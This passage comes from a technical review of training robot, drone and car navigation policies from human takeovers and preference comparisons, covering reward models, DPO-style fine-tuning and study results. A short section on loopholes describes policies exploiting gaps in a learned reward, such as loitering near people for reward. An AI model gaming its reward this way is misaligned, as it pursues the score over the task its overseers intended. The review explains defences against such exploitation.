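The retrained model passed 81.6% of 587 simulated scenes rebuilt from other takeovers, compared with 70.9% for the original model and 75.3% for one that copied the recorded drives directly. In scenes where other cars cut in, direct copying lowered the pass rate from 86.9% to 84.9%, while the new method raised it to 92.7%. In one scene, the original model braked at 2.5 m/s² and hit a pedestrian. The retrained model braked earlier, at up to 3.8 m/s², and let the pedestrian pass.

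The largest time shifts had the most effect, with a success rate of only 75.9% for shifts of up to 1.5 seconds. Some shifted trajectories left the road because a turn that is right at one point may be wrong 20 m earlier. The scoring network has to reject these trajectories. The other traffic replayed recorded movements and could not react to the car. The listed checks cover collisions and kerbs but not progress, so the results don't show whether the car makes fewer needless stops.

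### Feedback from ordinary drivers

Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, tested whether a car can learn from drivers' use of the pedals, even though most drivers who touch them aren't trying to teach it anything. Forty-three regular users of driver assistance, recruited within the company, drove a 4.5 km country road in a moving simulator with a Porsche system that controls only speed. The system learned from their use of the accelerator and brake and from changes to the set speed.

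After each drive, the program moved the start of every pedal correction earlier by half the correction's length, up to three seconds. It then averaged the driver's speed with the system's own, because people tend to overreact. If the system drove at 60 km/h and the driver accelerated to 70 for four seconds, then on the next drive the system would start speeding up two seconds earlier and aim for roughly 65. The program copied changes to the set speed directly.

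General satisfaction rose from 3.69 to 4.27 out of 5, and satisfaction with the car's speed rose from 3.06 to 4.14. The share of driving time with a correction fell from 55% to 23%. But everyone tried the ordinary system first, so some of the improvement may come from practice. Six people gave the learning system a lower general rating. Several of them preferred its speeds but disliked that it never explained why it ignored the number on the display. The system also learned from accidental inputs, which drivers found hard to undo.

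### Taste or danger

Averaging works for a driver who wants to go a little faster, but it would be dangerous after an emergency. If the system approaches a stopped lorry at 50 km/h and the driver brakes to a stop, the average is 25 km/h. Schwager and colleagues avoided this by excluding situations that the system was not designed to handle. For real roads, they propose sorting takeovers automatically and learning only from those that a driver repeats in the same place. In their earlier research on real roads, most takeovers reflected personal preferences, and drivers corrected the same few curves each time but left similar ones alone.

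Users sometimes take over to correct a mechanical fault, not because they prefer another path or see danger. The wheelchair drifted about 18 cm sideways over three seconds even when the model had planned a straight path, and the researchers attributed 34% of takeovers to errors of this kind. After they added a correction for the drift, the share fell to 10%. The training still treats the remaining takeovers alike, so the chair may learn to compensate for a mechanical fault as if the correction were the user's preference.

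When supervisors grade a takeover's delay, the team can also ask why they took over. Corrections that prevent danger should change, at full strength, the policy that every robot uses. Corrections that express a user's taste should change only that user's settings, and only after the user has repeated them. If the robot failed to follow its plan, the engineers should repair the controls and keep the takeover out of the training data.

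## Learning from comparisons between trajectories

Comparing two trajectories takes no driving skill, but each answer carries at most one bit of information, far too little to tell a robot what to do several times a second. Most methods therefore use the answers to train a *reward model*, a learned function that scores each moment of behaviour, and the robot then practises in simulation to raise its score. (Some newer methods train the policy on the comparisons directly, as the next section explains.)

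### From choices to rewards

The usual procedure is a loop:

1. The current policy drives in simulation, and the program cuts the recordings into short clips.
2. A person watches pairs of clips and picks the better one in each pair, or calls it a tie.
3. A neural network, the reward model, learns to give the preferred clips higher totals.
4. Reinforcement learning trains the policy to maximise the reward model's score.
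5. The improved policy produces new clips, and the loop starts again.

The repetition matters because the first policy drives badly. A reward model trained only on its clips would have no examples of good driving.

Step 3 normally uses the Bradley-Terry model. If R_A and R_B are the total rewards that the network gives to clips A and B, then:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

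loss = −log P(the clip the person chose)

Suppose the totals are 2 for clip A and 1 for clip B. The model then predicts a 0.73 probability that the person prefers A. The loss is 0.31 if the person picks A and 1.31 if they pick B. Training raises the total of the chosen clip and lowers the other. The size of the gradient on each total is one minus the probability the model gave to that choice, which is 0.27 for A and 0.73 for B, so answers with a low predicted probability change the model most. For a tie, the program averages the two losses, which pulls the totals together.

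The person judges whole clips, but the network scores single moments. One comparison doesn't show whether the person preferred a clip because the robot slowed down near a child or because it took the next corner smoothly. Over many pairs, the network learns to give higher rewards to the kinds of moments that keep appearing in preferred clips.

Comparisons also don't determine the overall level of the reward. Adding 2 points to every moment raises the totals of two equally long clips by the same amount, so the predictions stay the same, but the best behaviour may change. A robot that loses 1 point per second until it delivers its parcel will hurry, while one that gains 1 point per second does best by never arriving. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) report in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that this problem ruined learning in their experiments until they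 corrected for it. Many researchers avoid it by making every training run the same length, so that the robot gains nothing by delaying its arrival.

### Teaching a drone to loop

The acrobatic drone from the University of Zurich is the clearest example of the whole procedure on a flying robot. Merk and colleagues wanted it to fly continuous vertical loops, so they wrote a reward function that favours speed along a circle and penalises jerky commands and drifting out of the circle's plane. They then tried to teach the same manoeuvre from comparisons of 1.25-second clips.

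Their reward model is an ensemble of five networks. At each moment, the program takes the average of the five predictions and their spread, measured as a standard deviation. The averages add up along the clip, and the clip's spread is the square root of the sum of the squared spreads. The probability that the person prefers A is then:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((mean_A − mean_B) / √(spread_A² + spread_B²))

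Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts any number into a probability. If A's mean is higher by 1 and each clip has a spread of 0.5, the probability that the person prefers A is 0.92. With a spread of 2, it falls to 0.64. If the person picks B, the loss is 2.5 in the first case and 1.0 in the second, so odd answers about unfamiliar clips distort the model less.

The formula assumes that errors at different moments are independent. Under that assumption, a clip of 25 moments with a spread of 0.1 each has a total spread of 0.5. But a network that overrates one moment of a loop probably overrates the next one too, and if the errors are perfectly correlated, the total spread is 2.5.

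The program also adds a bonus to the reward wherever the networks disagree, which sends the drone into states worth asking about. Before each round of retraining, it resets the network that predicted the latest answers worst.

Merk and colleagues first tested the method with a simulated teacher, which always preferred the clip with the higher written reward. Each version received 1,000 labels and trained three times. The table gives the average of the best scores, measured by the written reward, and their standard deviation:

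| Training method | Score |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on the written reward | 432 ± 191 |
| Standard learning from comparisons | 239 ± 157 |
| With the ensemble formula | 281 ± 187 |
| With the formula and the bonus | 154 ± 174 |
| With the formula, the bonus and resetting | 382 ± 81 |

The full method reached 88.4% of the written reward's score, compared with 55.2% for the standard method. Each method had three runs and the scores varied a lot, so the difference could be due to chance. The researchers describe the bonus as one of the two largest contributions, but it lowered the score until they added resetting. The evidence is firmer for a simulated walking task, where the method raised the score from 77% to 88% of the written reward's, with much less variation between runs.

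One person then replaced the simulated teacher. This annotator gave usable answers to 1,000 of 1,064 comparisons and said "I can't tell" for the rest. Labelling and training together took 4 hours and 43 minutes, or about 16 seconds per comparison. The resulting policy flew loops on a real 220-gram drone without further training. The researchers also taught the drone a vertical figure of eight from human comparisons alone.

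The annotator's choices matched the reward they had written in only 60.7% of the pairs without a tie. A misunderstanding of the task can't explain the mismatch, but other factors could. The annotator never saw the same pair twice, so it is unclear how often they would have repeated their own choices. The program also picked some pairs because the networks' predictions differed, and those pairs were probably close calls. The annotator chose the first clip 56% of the time, which may reflect a habit or the way the program ordered the clips. The written reward was a poor predictor of one person's choices between short clips, but it may work better for evaluating complete loops.

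The study shows that one person can teach a real drone a difficult manoeuvre in an afternoon without a formula for it. Whether someone with no experience of drones could do the same is still untested. The real flights do not show that human comparisons produce better-looking loops. All four policies that the researchers put on the drone could fly loops, including the one trained on the written reward, and no independent viewers rated the results. The 88.4% figure doesn't show this either, because it measures success by the written reward and comes from simulated labels.

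### A ground robot in a crowd

In *Feedback-efficient Active Preference Learning for Socially Aware Robot Navigation*, Wang, Wang and Min (2022) used comparisons between trajectories to teach a robot to move courteously around people. Their method, FAPL, trained the robot to cross a simulated 22 by 20 m space among pedestrians who did not react to it.

An untrained robot moves so incoherently that people struggle to say which of two clips is better. The researchers therefore added clips from a policy that sought out unfamiliar states and from 500 trips that they drove themselves with a keyboard. Raters judged these demonstrations like any other clip, so a clumsy one could lose. Ten students and professionals in robotics made 1,500 comparisons between clips lasting about 15 seconds. At normal speed, that is about 12.5 hours of video, or 75 minutes per person. Whenever the reward model changed,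 the program rescored all the stored driving data so that the policy would not learn from outdated rewards.

In tests with 15 pedestrians, the FAPL robot spent 4.8% of its time within 0.3 m of someone. Among the robots trained on a written reward, the lowest figure was 25.1%, and that robot also took longer to arrive (38.7 seconds against 34.1). A robot trained on 1,500 comparisons without the exploration or the demonstrations spent 6.1%, so the comparisons probably account for most of the improvement. However, the written reward penalised only distances below 0.2 m, so it did not train robots to keep the 0.3 m distance used in the test.

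Ten people then walked around a real robot without knowing which of three policies was driving it. Participants who spent more than two seconds within 0.6 m of the robot rated FAPL highest for comfort and naturalness. The others noticed little difference in comfort. One participant liked that the robot turned aside early to leave enough space. Participants disliked the sudden stops of the other two policies, but some of those stops may have come from a hardware-protection rule that halted the robot whenever a policy commanded a turn of more than 90°. The result is encouraging but tentative, because the study had only ten participants and the paper presents the ratings only as a chart and describes no significance test.

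### Rankings from yes-or-no questions

Watching two clips for every answer is slow. In *HALO*, Seneviratne, An and colleagues (2025) instead showed annotators single camera frames and asked whether the robot could turn left, turn right, slow down or speed up, and whether it was in danger or driving badly. The frames, about 140,000 of them, came from recordings of people driving robots, including around 100 short drives that would have ended in a collision or other unsafe behaviour. Annotators could leave their answers unchanged from frame to frame until something in the scene changed.

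A formula uses these answers to score and rank possible actions, each a combination of speed and turning rate. The recorded action ranks first, and other actions score lower the further they are from it. The answers control how steeply the scores fall in each direction. If the robot was driving straight and could have turned left but not right, left turns rank above right turns. If the annotator reports danger, a slower action with a sharp turn ranks first instead.

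The reward model learns from these rankings through the Plackett-Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices. The person picks the best action, then the best of those left, and so on:

P(ranking) = Π exp(r_j) / (exp(r_j) + exp(r_j+1) + … + exp(r_n))

Here r_j is the reward of the action ranked in place j, and Π multiplies the terms for all places. Suppose three actions have rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The model picks the first with a probability of 0.67 and then the second with a probability of 0.73, so the ranking has a probability of 0.49 and a loss of 0.72. The reverse ranking has a loss of 3.72. With only two actions, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model.

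The researchers tested the reward on a Husky, a wheeled outdoor robot. They used it in two kinds of *offline reinforcement learning*, which trains a policy on recordings without new driving, and as an extra term in a conventional planner. The table gives the number of successful runs out of ten:

| Method | Crosswalk | Low light | Hallway with glass walls |
|---|---|---|---|
| HALO reward, offline learning | 8 | 9 | 8 |
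| HALO reward, offline learning with added behaviour cloning | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| HALO reward in the planner | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Written reward, offline learning | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Planner with a laser scanner | 8 | 10 | 0 |

The learned reward clearly beat the written one under the same training algorithm. Part of its advantage in the hallway came from the sensor, because the written reward relied on a laser scanner, which often misses glass. The training algorithm mattered just as much, since with the same learned reward the robot succeeded in 9 to 25 of 30 runs, depending on the algorithm.

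HALO is also closer to imitation than its rankings suggest, because nobody compared two actions and the formula assumes that the human driver's action is usually the best. Some of the robot's failures could not be fixed by any ranking of single frames. It sometimes avoided an obstacle, then turned back into it once it was out of view, and it did not seem to account for its own width.

### Do people add up rewards?

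The Bradley-Terry model, as most researchers use it, assumes that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. Suppose a delivery robot earns 3 points in one clip for racing down a lane towards a parked lorry that blocks it, and 1 point in another for turning slowly into a clear street. The model predicts that 88% of people will prefer the first clip. Most people would surely prefer the second, because they can see that the lorry will block the robot.

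Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a clip by its *regret*, which measures how much the robot's decisions reduced the reward it could have earned:

regret = value at the start − (reward during the clip + value at the end)

The value of a state is the most reward the robot could still earn from there. If this value is 10 at the start, 2 in the blocked lane and 9 in the clear street, the two regrets are 5 and 0. Using regret in place of total reward, the model gives the blocked lane a probability below 1%. This version of the formula applies when actions have predictable results. When outcomes are partly random, the researchers compare each action with the best one available, so choosing the best action has no regret even if it turns out badly.

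They tested the idea with 50 online workers, who made 1,812 choices about a van delivering goods on a grid. The workers first learned the rewards as dollar amounts, such as $50 for reaching the destination and −$50 for hitting a sheep. Regret predicted their choices with an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for total reward and 0.69 for guessing. These losses mean that the typical probability assigned to the option a worker chose was 57% for regret, 54% for total reward and 50% for guessing. Regret was the better model, but neither model predicted the choices well.

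With 18 to 90 choices, the regret model produced a nearly perfect policy more often than the total-reward model did, but with about 180 or more, both always produced one. But the researchers had collected some of the pairs specifically to help the total-reward model, and without those pairs its policy was worse than random driving.

People's preferences don't always match total reward on robot tasks either. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers could see each clip's total reward on the screen, but in some pairs most of them preferred the lower-scoring clip because the other one looked clumsy or indirect.

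The regret model has its own difficulties. The program has to re-estimate the best possible values whenever the reward model changes. *SP3O* (2026) points out that the people judging also need some idea of how good each action is, and proposes a model between the two.

There are also arguments for keeping the simple model. According to *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026), a network trained on the mistaken assumption that preferences reflect total reward will learn roughly the advantage of each action over the best one, and a policy that maximises this is still optimal, since the advantage is zero for the best action and negative for every other. But advantages depend on the surroundings. Turning left is best only where the left-hand street is clear, so a reward model of this kind may be misleading on a new map.

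Engineers can also avoid the problem by showing complete trips from the same starting point. Total reward and regret then rank the trips identically, provided chance doesn't affect the outcomes. But *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) acknowledges that longer recordings make it harder to work out which moments decided the choice.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to make people's answers fit a preference model instead of changing the model to fit their answers. They trained people to judge by total reward or by regret, and the answers closely matched the model taught when people judged the original task. When a follow-up study asked people to apply their training to a new task, their answers fitted neither model, possibly because the session was too tiring. Rewording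 the question also helped, but only for some models and settings. Teams that train annotators should therefore train them on the task they will judge.

### When annotators want different things

A single reward model hides disagreement between annotators. Suppose 70% of annotators want a delivery robot to give people a wide berth and 30% want it to take the direct route. The Bradley-Terry model fits these answers with a reward difference of 0.85, and a policy that maximises the reward then takes the wide route every time. The model would learn the same difference if every annotator only mildly preferred the wide route and chose it 70% of the time. Wang and colleagues combined their ten raters' answers into a single reward model.

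Training a separate reward model for each user avoids the compromise, but few users will label enough clips. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, divide users into groups instead. The program starts with a few reward models, assigns each user to the one that best predicts their labels, and retrains each model mainly on the labels of its assigned users. It then repeats the assignment and retraining. Other users' labels keep a small influence on each model, so that a model with only two or three assigned users does not overfit. The engineer chooses the number of groups, which limits how many policies the company has to test before release.

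Thirty simulated users each labelled 50 or 100 clips of simulated walking robots as good or bad. Dividing the users into three or five groups, with one model per group, satisfied them better than one shared model or 30 separate ones, both on average and among the least satisfied 30%. This largely held when the researchers corrupted 16% or 28% of the labels. But the users differed only in how they weighed three fixed qualities, including stability and energy use. The study involved neither real people nor navigation, and real pedestrians may disagree about qualities it left out.

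### Loopholes in a learned reward

Learned rewards can have loopholes, just as written ones do. Suppose annotators consistently prefer clips in which the robot slows down near people. The reward model may learn to give high reward whenever the robot is slow near a person, and a policy trained on it could get more reward by loitering near people than by delivering its parcel. Annotators had no chance to reject loitering because none of the original clips showed it. The Road Runner agent similarly exploited a gap in its learned blocker.

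Repeating the loop is the main defence, because annotators will see the loitering in the next batch of clips and reject it. This stops working when training continues after labelling ends. The bonus that Merk and colleagues use adds to the risk, because it attracts the drone to states where the reward model is least reliable. That is useful only while someone is still judging the results. Their annotator chose the final policy by watching it fly, which is a sensible last check.

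A reward that engineers can read is also useful. *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour* (Bewley, Lawry and Richards, 2023) replaces the neural network with a *reward tree*, a hierarchy of rules such as "altitude below 50". The program first gives each flight a score that fits the comparisons. The rules then sort individual moments into groups, and each group's reward is the average score per step of the flights its moments came from. For example, a group with three moments from a flight that averages +1 per step and one from a flight that averages −1 gets a reward of +0.5. The program adds rules that correct wrongly predicted comparisons and removes rules that contribute little.

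They tested trees on three simulated fast-jet tasks: following another aircraft, chasing it and approaching a runway. A simulated expert gave 1,000 comparisons per task, and the trees had about 20 groups. On a scale where random flying scores 0% and policies trained on the expert's own formula score 100%, policies trained on the trees typically scored 88% for following, 96% for chasing and 95% for the runway approach. Policies trained on neural networks scored at least about 99% on all three tasks.

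In return, the researchers could see what the tree for the chase had learned. It correctly gave a low reward to flying below an altitude of 50, and they traced this to 49 comparisons in which the expert had rejected the lower-flying jet. But it had not learned the ideal distance of 20 from the other aircraft, since none of its rules used a distance below 43. It also gave a high reward to one group of moments far from the other aircraft, based on a single moment in an otherwise good flight. A policy could exploit this kind of error, which would be very hard to find in a neural network.

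Learning the trees from the simulated expert was easier than it would be from real pilots, because the expert's formula used only quantities among the 30 available to the trees. A real pilot may react to something outside those 30.

### What video hides, and what reasons add

Annotators can't judge some qualities of a trajectory from video. Merk and colleagues note that their annotator could see the shape of a loop but not how fast the drone was rotating or how much energy it used, and that the judgment depended on the camera's viewpoint. Similarly, someone watching a video of a wheelchair can't feel it jerk. More viewpoints would help with judging shape, and a display of motor commands could reveal some of the rest. It is simpler to measure energy use and jerk directly, keep them in a written reward, and use comparisons for the qualities people can see.

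In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) combine the two rewards this way. The written reward covers progress, collisions and smooth control, and the learned reward has a weight of 0.1 or 0.2. The annotators also gave reasons for their choices, such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path". The reward model learned to predict both the choices and the reasons, which should make it rely more on the features that mattered to the annotators.

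The training data consisted of 350 comparisons in a two-dimensional off-road simulator. Three annotators then judged pairs of trajectories without knowing which policy had produced them. These are the results with a weight of 0.2:

| Reward model trained on | Trips completed | Preferred in blind comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 65% | 23% |
| Choices and reasons | 68% | 67% |
| Choices, with regularisation | 82% | 82% |
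| Choices and reasons, with regularisation | 73% | 80% |

The *regularisation* penalises large rewards and sudden changes in reward from one moment to the next. It is needed because many different moment-by-moment rewards fit the same choices, and some of them are erratic. Annotators' reasons for their choices made a large difference in the blind comparisons when the researchers used them alone, but regularisation did at least as well and takes none of the annotators' time. With a weight of 0.1, the two again scored about the same in these comparisons. A team should therefore try regularisation before asking annotators to explain every choice.

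## Fine-tuning pretrained navigation and driving models

Training large camera-based models against a reward model in simulation takes a lot of computation, so teams usually work in two stages. They first train the policy to imitate people in a large collection of recordings, then adjust it with a much smaller amount of feedback. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls the second stage *post-training* and defines it as any later refinement that uses supervision beyond the original demonstrations.

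Human takeovers are good data for fine-tuning because they come from situations the policy handles badly. But a short round of training on a few emergencies can damage what the policy learned from hundreds of hours of normal driving, so most methods keep the fine-tuned policy close to the pretrained one.

### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a way to train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model or any new driving. Researchers developed it for language models, and the wheelchair model ChairNav uses it too. It starts from the usual goal of reinforcement learning with a reward model, plus a penalty for change:

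maximise the average of R(s, y) − β × log(π(y | s) / π_ref(y | s))

Here y is a trajectory that the policy π produces in state s, and R is its reward. The *reference policy* π_ref is usually a frozen copy of the policy from before fine-tuning. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from π_ref.

This problem has an exact solution:

π(y | s) = π_ref(y | s) × exp(R(s, y) / β) / Z(s)

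The best policy takes the reference policy's probabilities, raises those of high-reward trajectories and lowers the others. Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Calculating it would require the reward of every possible trajectory, but DPO avoids this by solving the equation for the reward:

R(s, y) = β × log(π(y | s) / π_ref(y | s)) + β × log Z(s)

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Both trajectories in a pair start from the same state, so Z(s) cancels out. With y_p for the preferred trajectory and y_r for the rejected one, the loss is:

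loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(y_p | s) / π_ref(y_p | s)) − log(π(y_r | s) / π_ref(y_r | s))])

As before, σ converts any number into a probability. Every term is a probability computed by one of the two policies, so engineers can minimise the loss by ordinary supervised learning on stored pairs.

Suppose a delivery robot approaches a parked scooter. The pretrained policy gives a 60% probability to squeezing past it and 10% to the wide turn that its supervisor prefers. Training starts from a copy of this policy, so the predicted probability that the supervisor prefers the wide turn is initially 50%, and the loss is 0.69. If training moves both trajectories to 30%, the wide turn becomes three times as likely and the squeeze half as likely, so the odds between them shift by a factor of six. With β = 1, this shift raises the predicted probability to 86% and lowers the loss to 0.15. With β = 0.1, the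 odds would have to shift by a factor of about 60 million to reach 86%. A small β therefore lets training pull the policy much further from the pretrained one.

The reference policy doesn't prevent every kind of damage. If both trajectories fell to 5%, the wide turn would have half its original probability and the squeeze a twelfth. The odds between them would shift by the same factor of six, so the loss would also be 0.15. The other 90% of the probability would be on trajectories that nobody had compared.

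### Turning takeovers into pairs

When a person takes over from a policy, the person's action and the policy's form a ready-made pair. *From Imitation to Alignment* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used such pairs to fine-tune FlowPilot, a policy for pavement robots that relies on one camera and a rough GPS position, without a map. It takes in about half a second of video and plans the next four seconds.

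FlowPilot first learned from existing recordings of other robots, people and cars. It then learned from a new dataset, SideWalks-300, which contains about 300 hours of people remotely driving 281 robots through several cities. The dataset has 48,508 segments and about 19.4 million video frames.

More recordings made the policy more versatile but not more precise. The robots differ slightly in their cameras and mechanics, so a policy trained on all of them may steer any particular one a little wrongly. The fine-tuning stage adapts it to one robot:

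1. An operator watches the path that the policy predicts and takes over when it looks unsafe or inconsiderate.
2. The program stores the person's trajectory as the preferred one and the policy's prediction as the rejected one.
3. The engineers train a small set of added weights on these pairs and leave the rest of the network unchanged.

The real takeovers came to about 13,000 frames, or 11 minutes at the dataset's 20 frames a second. In the simulated tests, a path-planning program took over in place of a human. According to the paper's appendix, it did so when the predicted path averaged more than 1 m from a reference route, or when the robot came close to a collision or the edge of the pavement. The program produced between 46,000 and 91,000 frames for each type of robot.

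### Why FlowPilot doesn't push the rejected trajectory away

FlowPilot produces a trajectory in two steps. A scoring network chooses one of 64 standard trajectories, called *anchors*, for common manoeuvres such as a gentle left turn. A second network then adapts the chosen anchor to the scene by *flow matching*. It starts from a noisy version of the anchor and repeatedly predicts how each point should move until the path is smooth.

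The scoring network can learn from a pair much as in DPO. If h_p is the anchor closest to the person's trajectory and h_r the one closest to the policy's, then:

score loss = −log σ(β × [log p(h_p | s) − log p(h_r | s)])

Lowering the rejected anchor's probability is fairly safe here because that probability can only go to the other 63 anchors, which are all recognisable manoeuvres. A separate penalty keeps the scores close to those of the pretrained reference policy.

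The second network works with continuous positions, so many good paths lie close to a rejected one. A path that passes 10 cm from a scooter is almost the same as one that passes 40 cm from it, so pushing the network away from the first can also push it away from the second. Training against a rejected path also doesn't show the network which path to take instead, and the error it tries to increase can grow without limit, whereas an error being reduced stops at zero. For these reasons, He and colleagues warn of unstable gradients and damage to nearby feasible actions.

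They therefore train the second network to reproduce the person's trajectory when it starts from the preferred anchor. When it starts from the rejected anchor, they pull its output back towards the anchor's standard shape. Another penalty keeps its predictions close to those of the pretrained network.

This design can handle poorly the small corrections needed to adapt to a particular robot. If the operator moves the robot only 10 cm to the left, both trajectories may have the same closest anchor. The score loss then has no effect, and the second network has two targets for that anchor, the person's path and the standard shape.

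### What FlowPilot gained and lost

The simulated tests used a standard robot and two altered ones with different cameras and dynamics. Each version had 300 trials on 20 m of pavement with obstacles. The table gives the share of trials that ended in each way for the standard robot and for the altered robot that did worst:

| Version | Standard: success | Standard: collision | Standard: left the pavement | Altered: success | Altered: collision | Altered: left the pavement |
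|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| HG-DAgger | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| Preference tuning without a reference policy | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| Full preference tuning | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.16 |

Full preference tuning raised the success rate on all three robots. It also reduced collisions on the standard robot, but that robot left the pavement in 14% of trials, up from 1%. Collisions more than doubled on the altered robot in the table.

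Timeouts, which the table leaves out, help to explain this. Subtracting the pretrained policy's other results on the altered robot leaves 54% of trials as timeouts, and the same subtraction after fine-tuning leaves none. Fine-tuning seems to have made a robot that often got stuck keep moving, but more of the trials that no longer timed out ended in a collision than at the goal. That would be a poor exchange on a real pavement, where a stuck robot can usually wait for help.

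The third row suggests that the reference policy matters more than the comparisons. Without the reference policy, preference tuning did about as well as HG-DAgger, which only copies the takeovers, and both made the standard robot worse than before fine-tuning. A further test would be to copy the takeovers while keeping the policy close to the reference. If that did as well as the full method, it would mean the rejected trajectories add little.

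The tests on real pavements covered 16 routes totalling about 2.8 km, mostly with a wheeled robot. He and colleagues credit the delivery company Coco Robotics with the platform. Fine-tuning lowered the share of the distance under human control from 2.0% to 1.2% and cut takeovers per unit of distance by 52%. The robot also followed social norms for 92.8% of the distance, up from 90.4%.

Over 2.8 km, though, the reduction in human control was 22 m. The operators decided when to take over, so their expectations could have influenced the result if they knew which version was running. The fine-tuned version again needed less help in ten further trials at dusk and at night, over about 17.8 km. The choice of model made a bigger difference than fine-tuning. The best of the earlier models, retrained on the same data, needed human control for 8.1% of the distance, compared with 2.0% for FlowPilot before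 fine-tuning.

The fine-tuned robot still got stuck in some situations. When pedestrians and other robots narrowed the path, it sometimes kept stopping until someone intervened, and at one crossing it did not move while a pedestrian was nearby.

### Copying first, then comparing

Preference training can make a good action more likely, but it works poorly if the policy almost never produces that action. In *TakeAD*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) address this by alternating DAgger with preference training. They tested the method on a car in the CARLA simulator, where the expert was PDM-Lite, a rule-based program that reads the exact positions of other road users from the simulator.

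Each round has three steps:

1. The policy drives while the expert program runs in the background. The program takes over for two seconds when it predicts a collision or when its steering differs from the policy's by more than 0.2.
2. The policy learns to imitate the expert on a mixture of these takeovers and the original demonstrations.
3. The policy trains on pairs from the newest takeovers, with the expert's action as the preferred one and the policy's current first choice as the rejected one.

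The policy chooses from fixed lists, with 4,096 trajectories and a few levels of throttle, brake and steering. Lowering the probability of a rejected item is therefore less of a problem than in FlowPilot's second network. The preference loss is a variant of DPO called SimPO, which has no reference policy:

loss = −log σ(β × [log π(y_p | s) − log π(y_r | s)] − γ)

The constant γ sets the required margin between the two actions. Liu and colleagues shift the loss so that it reaches zero once the expert's action is the policy's first choice. This shift and the return to the original demonstrations in every round both limit how far the policy changes.

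They compared the steps on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 difficult routes. The driving score combines progress with penalties for violations, and a successful route is one completed in time without any violation:

| Training after imitation | Driving score | Successful routes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.8 | 25.4% |
| DAgger only | 63.6 | 29.8% |
| Preferences only | 63.4 | 33.2% |
| DAgger, then preferences | 65.9 | 34.9% |
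| Four rounds of both | 71.4 | 40.8% |

Adding preferences to DAgger raised the success rate by 5 points, while adding DAgger to preferences raised it by less than 2. So the rejected actions seem to carry useful information here, and most of the benefit came from them. Repeated rounds also helped, but progress stopped after the fourth. The car then succeeded on about 40% of routes, compared with 83% for the expert program, which had perfect information while the car had only cameras.

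The results say little about human takeovers, which often come late, because the program compares its steering with the car's continuously.

### Learning from the steps between takeovers

Pairs from takeovers correct the policy only in the states where someone took over. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Deployable Vision-driven UAV River Navigation via Human-in-the-loop Preference Alignment*, wanted the correction to spread to the states in between. Their method, SPAR-H, trained a drone to follow a river with human supervisors, and it uses each pair twice:

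- The policy learns directly to give the person's action a higher probability than its own, with a loss like DPO's but without a reference policy.
- A reward model learns to score the person's action above the policy's. It then scores the steps that the person did not interrupt, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy on those steps.

The second part ignores states where the policy has already moved too far from its version at the start of the update. Unlike Expert Intervention Learning, it doesn't assume that all uninterrupted driving is acceptable, but it relies on the reward model's scores for actions that nobody compared.

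In a simulator, a person supervised five flights by an inexperienced policy and overrode 144 of its 846 actions. The researchers trained every method on these recordings and tested each from the same five starting positions used in training. SPAR-H covered the most river on average and varied least between starts. The direct loss alone came second, ahead of HG-DAgger and COACH. Five starting positions are too few to establish this ranking.

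Ordinary DPO did poorly in this test. Wang and colleagues suspect that its updates were too conservative for so little data, and the formulas support this. Suppose the policy gives its own action a probability of 80% and the person's 5%. Without a reference policy, the predicted probability of the person's choice is only 6%, so the gradient is 0.94. With a reference policy just copied from the current policy, the prediction is always 50% and the gradient only 0.5, however wrong the policy is. The reference policy prevented damage in FlowPilot, but here it may have slowed necessary learning. An engineer should probably keep it when the pretrained policy is already good and weaken its influence when the policy is still poor.

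The team then flew a real drone along about 1.7 km of the Wabash River in Indiana. The drone made five flights, each limited by its battery, and took 377 steps in total. SPAR-H retrained the policy every ten steps if there had been takeovers. In the first two flights, the drone kept turning on the spot beyond a bridge because its software misjudged where the water was. By the fifth flight, it passed a highway bridge without help, despite the same kind of error.

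The takeover rate fell below 23% in the second half of the journey, so the person may still have chosen more than one action in five. The flights seem to have covered successive stretches of the river, so the later ones may have been easier. No other method was tested on the real drone. The flights show that a policy can keep learning from takeovers in the field, but not how much SPAR-H contributed.

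### Tuning a car's style

Besides improving safety, fine-tuning can adapt a driving model to passengers' preferences. A model trained on everyone's driving tends to reproduce the most common behaviour, such as staying behind a slow cyclist, even if some passengers would rather overtake. In *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2025) set out to make a car drive more aggressively using TrajHF, a method developed partly by the carmaker Li Auto.

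The method rewards a planned trajectory for how close it comes to the human driver's, on average and at its end. Despite the title, it does not learn a reward from people's judgments. The team collected 4,489 clips of aggressive human driving, using drivers' takeovers to find scenes in which style matters and rules to mark the key moments. People checked a sample.

For each scene, the model generates eight trajectories, and the program compares their rewards:

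advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes trajectories with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. This is *group relative policy optimisation*, which needs no value function. A small additional loss encourages the model to keep producing the trajectories of its pretrained version.

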